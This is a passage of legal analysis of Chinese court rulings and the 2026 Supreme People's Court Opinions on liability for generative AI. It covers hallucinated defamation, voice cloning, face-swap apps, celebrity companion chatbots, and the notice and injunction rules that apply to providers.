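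Cheng expects more of a provider whose system has searched the web. Such a provider resembles someone who reposts news, and it should make reasonable checks. If the answer cites a real page that supports it, the provider has done enough, even if the page is wrong. If the page does not exist, or the claim appears in no accessible source, the provider is negligent. For example, an AI search service might find an article about a lawyer whose client went to prison, and answer that the lawyer went to prison. No source contains that claim, so the provider would be negligent even if nobody had complained.

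Cheng also says that a false answer seen only by its subject normally does not count as publication, because reputation is what other people think of someone. Cheng makes an exception if other people are reasonably likely to see the answer. Baidu's answer would probably qualify, because an ordinary search for Li's name repeatedly returned the false claim.

Xu Wei (2024), by contrast, argues in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* that the notice rule fits generative AI well and applies directly rather than by analogy. A complainant can identify the output with chat records and screenshots, and the provider must then prevent the harmful content from appearing again. Xu would limit this duty in time and adjust it to the business model and the technology. Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, applies the rule to copyright by analogy. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, Xiong thinks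 the necessary measures can include changing the model's parameters.

The notice rule has the advantage of requiring something providers can do, which is to investigate a statement that someone has shown to be false. But the victim has to find the falsehood first, and by then a client or an employer may have read it. Xu's version may still allow liability under the ordinary fault rule before anyone complains, because he regards the notice rule as a ground for liability and not as an immunity.

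*生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (Yang et al., 2026), a report from Renmin University's law school, calls for new legislation to put AI providers in their own category, between technical services and content publishers. A provider's duties would vary with its control over the model and its users. At the training stage, a company that built its own model would owe the most care, one that retrained somebody else's model would answer mainly for the retraining, and one that only rented a model would owe the least. A provider that serves the public directly would have to supervise its users more closely than one that sells access to app developers. Providers would also have to keep logs of prompts and outputs, and a court could presume fault if a provider refused to disclose necessary information.

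The logs may be the most useful part of this proposal, since a victim often has little evidence beyond a screenshot. The case for a new category is weaker. Judges can already consider control when they decide fault, and Yang and colleagues cite the Hangzhou Ultraman case as an example of a flexible fault test. A provider's control over its model is also a poor guide to the harm it can cause. An app that rents its model could spread a false report of a conviction as widely as Baidu did, and the victim might have no practical way to sue the model's developer.

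### Articles 3 and 7 of the 2026 Opinions

Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions makes fault liability the default, as in the Hangzhou case. Under the article, judges should consider the setting in which the AI operates, how autonomous and transparent it is, and how serious and widespread the harm could be. They should also consider what developers and providers did to prevent infringement, what was technically possible, and how far users could foresee and control the harm. Fang thinks the standard for fault needs to be more workable, and the article does leave judges to decide how to weigh these factors.

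Article 7 covers generated content that infringes reputation, privacy or another personality right. The victim must give the provider preliminary evidence and their real identity. If the provider then fails to promptly stop generating the content or take other necessary measures, it is liable for the harm. Article 7 would not cover the Hangzhou user's claim, because he lost at most money and an opportunity.

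Article 7 has a separate rule that makes users liable if they maliciously prompt a system to generate infringing content. The victim can also claim against the provider if it does not stop the output or block the prompts after notice. In another case reported by Yangcheng Evening News, a financial blogger had an AI app expand a 1,700-character document containing false material about an executive to more than 15,000 characters, then published the result. The Guangzhou Internet Court held the blogger liable. Under Article 7, the executive's company could normally have claimed against the app's provider only if it had complained and the provider had not acted.

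The Supreme People's Court does not expect providers to review everything in advance. Zhou Jiahai attributed this to the unpredictability of prompts and the volume of output, Cheng Zijiao reported.

A provider may be liable even before it receives a complaint. People's Court Daily reports that the court's judicial committee would not rule out applying the red-flag rule if a provider ignored an obvious risk of infringement. The Opinions have no separate article on this, and the rule would have to be extended somewhat to cover hallucinations when no user has done anything wrong.

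A provider might also be liable for ordinary fault before it receives notice. Under Article 7, judges should be cautious about holding providers liable, and Zhou's explanation suggests that the duty to act begins with a complaint. But under Article 3, judges should consider preventive measures, which would matter little in reputation cases if liability depended only on how the provider responded to complaints. Article 7 does not limit liability to cases where the provider received notice, so the reading that allows liability before notice seems slightly better.

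### The Nanjing ruling under Article 7

Li would probably still win under Article 7. Baidu's system generated the false claim, and the claim damaged his reputation. His lawyer's letter would be adequate notice if it identified him and included some evidence, such as a screenshot of the answer and proof that he was still practising. The telephone complaints might not qualify as notice on their own. Since Baidu never completely removed the false claim, it would struggle to show that it had promptly done what was necessary.

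The reasoning would change, though. The Nanjing judges emphasised that Baidu had composed and published the answer, while Article 7 focuses on what a provider does after notice. If Li had sued without complaining first, he would have had to rely on Article 3 or the red-flag rule. His best argument would be that a search company can expect people to look up lawyers by name, and can require a reliable source before its system reports a conviction.

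Article 7 might help a future claimant get damages. Under the ordinary notice rule, a service that ignores a complaint shares liability only for the additional harm this causes. Article 7's sentence on AI hallucinations refers to the harm caused, without that limit, so a claimant could also seek compensation for earlier harm. Judges may resist this if the provider had no reason to know of the error before the complaint.

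They will also have to decide which measures are good enough. NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that Li has received a written apology from Baidu and that Baidu's AI now seems to be blocking his name. Blocking a name is a simple way to stop a falsehood, but it also hides accurate information about Li, a lawyer whose clients may be looking for him, and could affect other people with the same name. Blocking only unsupported claims about convictions would serve Li better but be harder to do reliably.

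## Rights in a person's voice and face

Baidu's answer identified Li Xiaoliang by name and photograph. A cloned voice, however, usually comes without a name, and a face-swap video may show one person's costume and movements with another person's face. Voice-cloning and face-swap cases therefore often depend on identifiability, meaning whether the public, or the relevant part of it, can connect the voice or image with a particular person.

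Article 1018 of the Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image, in a video, sculpture, drawing or other medium, by which people can identify a specific person. Under Article 1019, nobody may make, use or publish someone's portrait without their consent unless the law provides otherwise. The article also forbids defacing a portrait or forging one with information technology. The Code has no detailed rules on voices, and under Article 1023 courts protect a person's voice by applying the portrait rules with any necessary adjustments.

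The right to personal information is wider than the rights in a portrait or voice. It covers recorded information about an identified or identifiable person, and a company generally needs consent or another legal ground to collect, analyse or use it. A portrait or voice claim requires that people can recognise the claimant in the AI system's output, but a personal information claim can succeed because of what went into the system.

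### Yin's voice

Yin, a voice actor, discovered that videos on several popular apps used an AI copy of her voice. She traced it to a text-to-speech product, which reads out any text a user types. The Beijing Internet Court's case summary explains how her recordings got there:

1. A media company hired Yin to make sound recordings and owned the copyright in them.
2. The media company gave the audio to a software company under a data agreement.
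3. The software company used one of the recordings to build the text-to-speech product, which it sold on another company's cloud platform.
4. A reseller ordered the product from the software company for the operator of a dubbing app.
5. The operator connected the product to its app through a programming interface and offered the voice to users unchanged.

Yin sued all five companies, seeking 600,000 yuan, according to a summary for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The court ruled on 23 April 2024 that a person's interest in their voice extends to an AI copy if the copy is identifiable. A copy is identifiable if its timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation lead the general public, or the public in the relevant field, to connect it with that person. The judges examined the product in court and found that it closely matched Yin's voice. They also noted that the software company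 had used only her voice to build it.

The reference to the relevant field helps narrators like Yin, since colleagues and regular listeners may recognise them even if most of the public could not name them. The judges' point about using a single voice could matter more in later cases. If a company blended recordings of fifty narrators into one synthetic voice without their consent, listeners might not connect it with any of them, and a voice claim would probably fail. The narrators might do better with a personal information claim.

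ciplawyer.cn's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* reports that the app's operator said in its defense that it had obtained the voice lawfully from the software company, which said it had obtained the audio from the media company. The media company relied on its copyright. The judges accepted that it owned the recordings but held that this did not entitle it to let others clone Yin's voice without her informed consent.

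That seems right, because copyright in a recording gives control over copies of that performance, while a clone can produce sentences that Yin never agreed to say. Similarly, under Article 1019 of the Code, a photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait still needs the sitter's consent to publish it.

The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan between them. It based the sum on the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played the product in question. The app's operator, the cloud platform and the reseller paid nothing because they were not at fault. The operator had bought the product at a reasonable price and could reasonably assume that Yin had agreed.

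However, the operator had to apologise to Yin, as did the software company. The court's summary describes only the media and software companies as infringers, which makes the operator's apology hard to explain. WIPO's version makes more sense, because in it the operator also infringed Yin's interest in her voice but lacked the fault needed for damages.

A company can be liable for using a cloned voice even if a supplier made the recording. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a typical case about a bookseller that had hired a livestreamer to promote its parenting books. The livestreamer's videos combined clips of a well-known speaker on parenting with an AI copy of the speaker's voice, and viewers could click through to the bookseller's shop. The bookseller had agreed in its contract to take responsibility for any infringement in the videos, but it never checked whether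 the speaker had consented. On 18 July 2025 the Beijing Internet Court ordered the bookseller to apologise and pay 120,000 yuan.

The dubbing app had bought an anonymous voice through a reseller, whereas the bookseller's videos prominently showed a well-known person, which the judges thought made the risk obvious. China Youth Daily reports that under the 2026 Opinions, consumers themselves can seek punitive damages when an AI impersonation of a celebrity in a sales promotion amounts to fraud.

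### Face swaps under three different rights

A face-swap app lets users put their own faces into existing videos. The operator needs videos to use as templates, and the people in them may not have agreed to this use.

Liao and Wu, two models known for short videos in traditional Chinese dress, found that an app was charging users for templates made from their videos. The operator had hired another company to replace the models' faces with other people's, but the templates kept the makeup, hairstyles, clothing, movements, lighting and camera changes. On 20 June 2024, the Beijing Internet Court found that the operator had infringed the models' rights in their personal information but not their portrait rights, according to Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024).

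The portrait claim failed because the judges thought an ordinary viewer would identify the person whose face was now in the video. They accepted that a portrait can include more than a face, such as a distinctive body part or a highly recognisable movement, but they regarded the makeup, clothes and camera work as separable from the person. The operator had also not defaced or forged the models' portraits.

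The personal information claim depended on how the operator had made the templates. To replace Liao's face, the software had to analyse her features and expressions and merge them with those in a still photograph. The operator argued that it had not processed her information because another company supplied the technology. The judges rejected this, since the operator had collected the videos and had them processed without her consent. *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (Cao, 2024) puts the award at 3,500 yuan, including 1,000 yuan for mental distress. The operator also had to apologise.

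In an earlier case in Chongqing, the face of the claimant, Peng, was still visible. An app's operator had offered his portrait to paying members for face swaps without his consent. The Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held in a final judgment of 19 May 2023 that this infringed his portrait right. He had asked for more than 50,000 yuan and received 3,000 yuan and an apology. According to WIPO's summary, an operator cannot necessarily escape liability by showing that its app is no longer in the app stores. A court may check whether people can still get the app elsewhere, whether it still receives updates and who collects the fees.

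A case in Shanghai's Jiading district concerned copyright in the source video. The claimant in such a case must own the copyright in the footage, which may belong to a studio or a camera operator, and the person on screen need not be recognisable.

The choice of right therefore affects who can sue and what they must prove. Peng could rely on his face, but a model whose face no longer appears needs evidence of how the operator made the template. A studio can sue over its footage even if the model does not object.

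### When the face has gone

The Beijing ruling appears to let a company use everything distinctive about a performer except the face. Liao's followers might recognise her series from the costume and gestures within seconds, and the operator used her work to attract paying customers.

Many people wear traditional dress and classical makeup. If these counted as part of Liao's portrait, she might be able to stop other models from using the same style. It would also be hard to say how much of an outfit someone could copy before infringing her rights.

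The judges' choice of whose recognition counts is harder to defend. In Yin's case, it was enough if people in the relevant field could recognise her voice. In another of the Beijing court's typical cases, a member of a photography chat group used AI to turn another member's profile photograph into a revealing anime-style picture and posted it to the group. The judges found that the group could identify the victim from the face shape, the pose and the conversation around the picture, and did not ask whether a stranger could. In Liao's case, however, the court's summary refers to the general public, although her followers were the people most likely to recognise her.

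Asking Liao's followers might not have changed the result. A follower who sees another woman in Liao's costume may realise that someone has copied Liao's video without believing that the woman is Liao. The portrait right protects people from being shown without consent, and it is doubtful that the template still showed Liao. The case would have been closer if she had been known for an unusual movement that the template kept.

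Liao received only limited protection. Her personal information claim succeeded because the operator had run her real face through its software. It would not have succeeded against a company that filmed a different model in the same costume or generated a similar scene from a written description. The small award also gives operators little reason to ask permission first.

Copyright could cover some of what the portrait right does not, and the Beijing judges left any claim over the video itself to its rights holders. Sun Mingxi, one of the judges, told Global Times that the operator had profited from other people's work on the makeup, clothing and camera changes. She suggested that the rights holders could base a claim on their labour and competitive interests. A model who owns her videos therefore has several possible claims, while a model hired by a studio for a day may have only the personal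 information claim.

That claim could be harder to win against a company that trains a model. Under Article 6 of the 2026 Opinions, training on lawfully public personal information generally does not infringe anyone's rights, provided the use is within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. Uses that significantly affect someone's interests still need consent where the law requires it.

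Liao would probably still win, because making a template from her video is not model training. A company that trained a general face-swapping model on thousands of public videos would have a better defence, but judges would also have to consider how sensitive the information was and what uses the people in the videos could reasonably have expected.

### The celebrity companion

Another Beijing case concerned an accounting app whose users could create an AI companion and choose its name, picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend, sibling or mother. Many users created companions based on a celebrity surnamed He and uploaded He's photographs. The app sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users.

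Users could also train the companions by submitting pictures and lines of dialogue, which other users helped review. The software sorted the material and used it in conversations, sending users flirtatious messages and pictures of He.

The Beijing Internet Court held that the operator had infringed He's name and portrait rights, as well as He's general personality rights, which protect dignity and personal freedom where no more specific right applies. In the judges' view, the companion used He's whole public image, including name, face and personality traits. Users could choose any relationship with the companion and feel as if they were dealing with the real person, and He had not agreed to any of this. The court ordered the operator to apologise and pay damages. The operator appealed but later withdrew the appeal, and the Supreme People's Court then named the ruling a typical case.

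The judges treated the operator as a content provider, not a neutral technical service, even though its users had chosen the celebrity, uploaded the photographs and written much of the dialogue. The operator had written the rules and algorithms that encouraged users to supply infringing material, and it used that material to provide the app's main feature.

This is stricter than the ruling against the Hangzhou LoRA platform, which was liable only for contributing to its users' copyright infringement. Both operators promoted what their users had made, but the accounting app also organised users' contributions and built them into its own conversations.

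The same court reached a different result in a case about two virtual characters. A former employee of one of their creators was selling digital models of them on a website. The characters were not based directly on real people, so the claim was for copyright, not portrait rights. The court ordered the seller to pay damages but did not hold the website's operator jointly liable. It considered the type of service, how far the operator had intervened in the content, whether the operator profited directly and how well known the characters were.

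The celebrity ruling could apply to current companion chatbots. If an app recommends a chatbot based on a singer and uses conversations with users to make it more convincing, its operator is in much the same position as the accounting app's operator. If a user privately tells a general-purpose chatbot to talk like the singer, the provider has done much less to create the imitation, so the judges' reasoning about organising users would be hard to apply.

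### Articles 4 and 8 of the 2026 Opinions

Article 4 of the 2026 Opinions covers AI imitations of living and dead people. Unless the law provides otherwise, someone infringes personality rights, such as the rights in name and portrait, if they use AI to process a person's name or portrait without consent, generate a digital image that identifies the person, and use or publish it. For recognisable images, this largely repeats the Chongqing and celebrity rulings. It does not change the result for Liao's portrait claim, because the template still has to identify her.

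The wording on images is narrower than Article 1019 of the Civil Code, which also forbids making a portrait without consent. It is unclear whether the drafters meant to leave out pictures that nobody uses or publishes. Other rights may cover some private abuse. In the chat-group case, the man also sent the victim deformed and revealing pictures in private messages, and the court held that these pictures violated the victim's dignity.

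The voice rule closely follows Yin's case. It applies when someone uses a person's voice as training material without consent and generates an identifiable voice that imitates features such as timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation. Training alone does not appear to be enough under this rule, since the speaker must be identifiable from the generated voice.

The reference to training material may cause problems because some systems can imitate a voice from a short sample that a user uploads, without further training. A judge could treat the sample as training material in a loose sense, or apply Article 1023 of the Civil Code directly. It would be strange for the speaker to lose protection because copying had become easier.

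Under Article 4, using an identifiable digital image or voice for misconduct or false statements also infringes a person's reputation if it lowers the public's opinion of them. The victim can be the person imitated or somebody else. For example, if someone uses a clone of an actor's voice to falsely accuse a director of theft, both the actor and the director may have a claim. The court in the chat-group case had already found that a degrading AI picture damaged the reputation of the person shown, but Article 4's protection of other people goes further than the rulings on cloned voices and swapped faces.

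The protection of the dead is also new compared with those rulings. If someone makes or uses a digital likeness of a dead person without authority and harms that person's name, portrait or reputation, the spouse, children and parents can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code. Other close relatives can sue only if none of them is alive. Article 4 does not settle what happens when a widow wants an AI version of her husband and his children object. It also does not specify who can give permission, although any use must respect public order and good morals.

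Article 8 covers injunctions, which can stop an infringement before a court decides the full case. Under Article 997 of the Code, an applicant must have evidence of a current or imminent infringement and show that waiting would cause harm that is difficult to repair. Si Yanli, deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, gave the example of someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual video. According to Xinhua, Si explained that a court can order the user to stop, and network services and AI providers to take the necessary measures promptly.

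The courts were already granting injunctions against individuals. People's Court Daily describes a case that did not involve AI, in which two bloggers with more than 20 million followers in total encouraged their fans to abuse another blogger. They continued after the victim sued for defamation. A court in Changchun ordered them to stop for six months or face fines, detention or prosecution. In publishing the case, the Supreme People's Court told judges to consider how quickly the material is spreading, whether later compensation could repair the harm, and whether the order goes further than necessary.

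Extending these orders to AI providers is probably the most useful addition in the two articles. Article 997 refers to ordering the wrongdoer to stop, but the person who made a fabricated video may be anonymous, and other users may be able to generate more. An order against the provider could require it to block the victim's photographs or the prompts that produce the videos. Such an order would be much less effective against someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.
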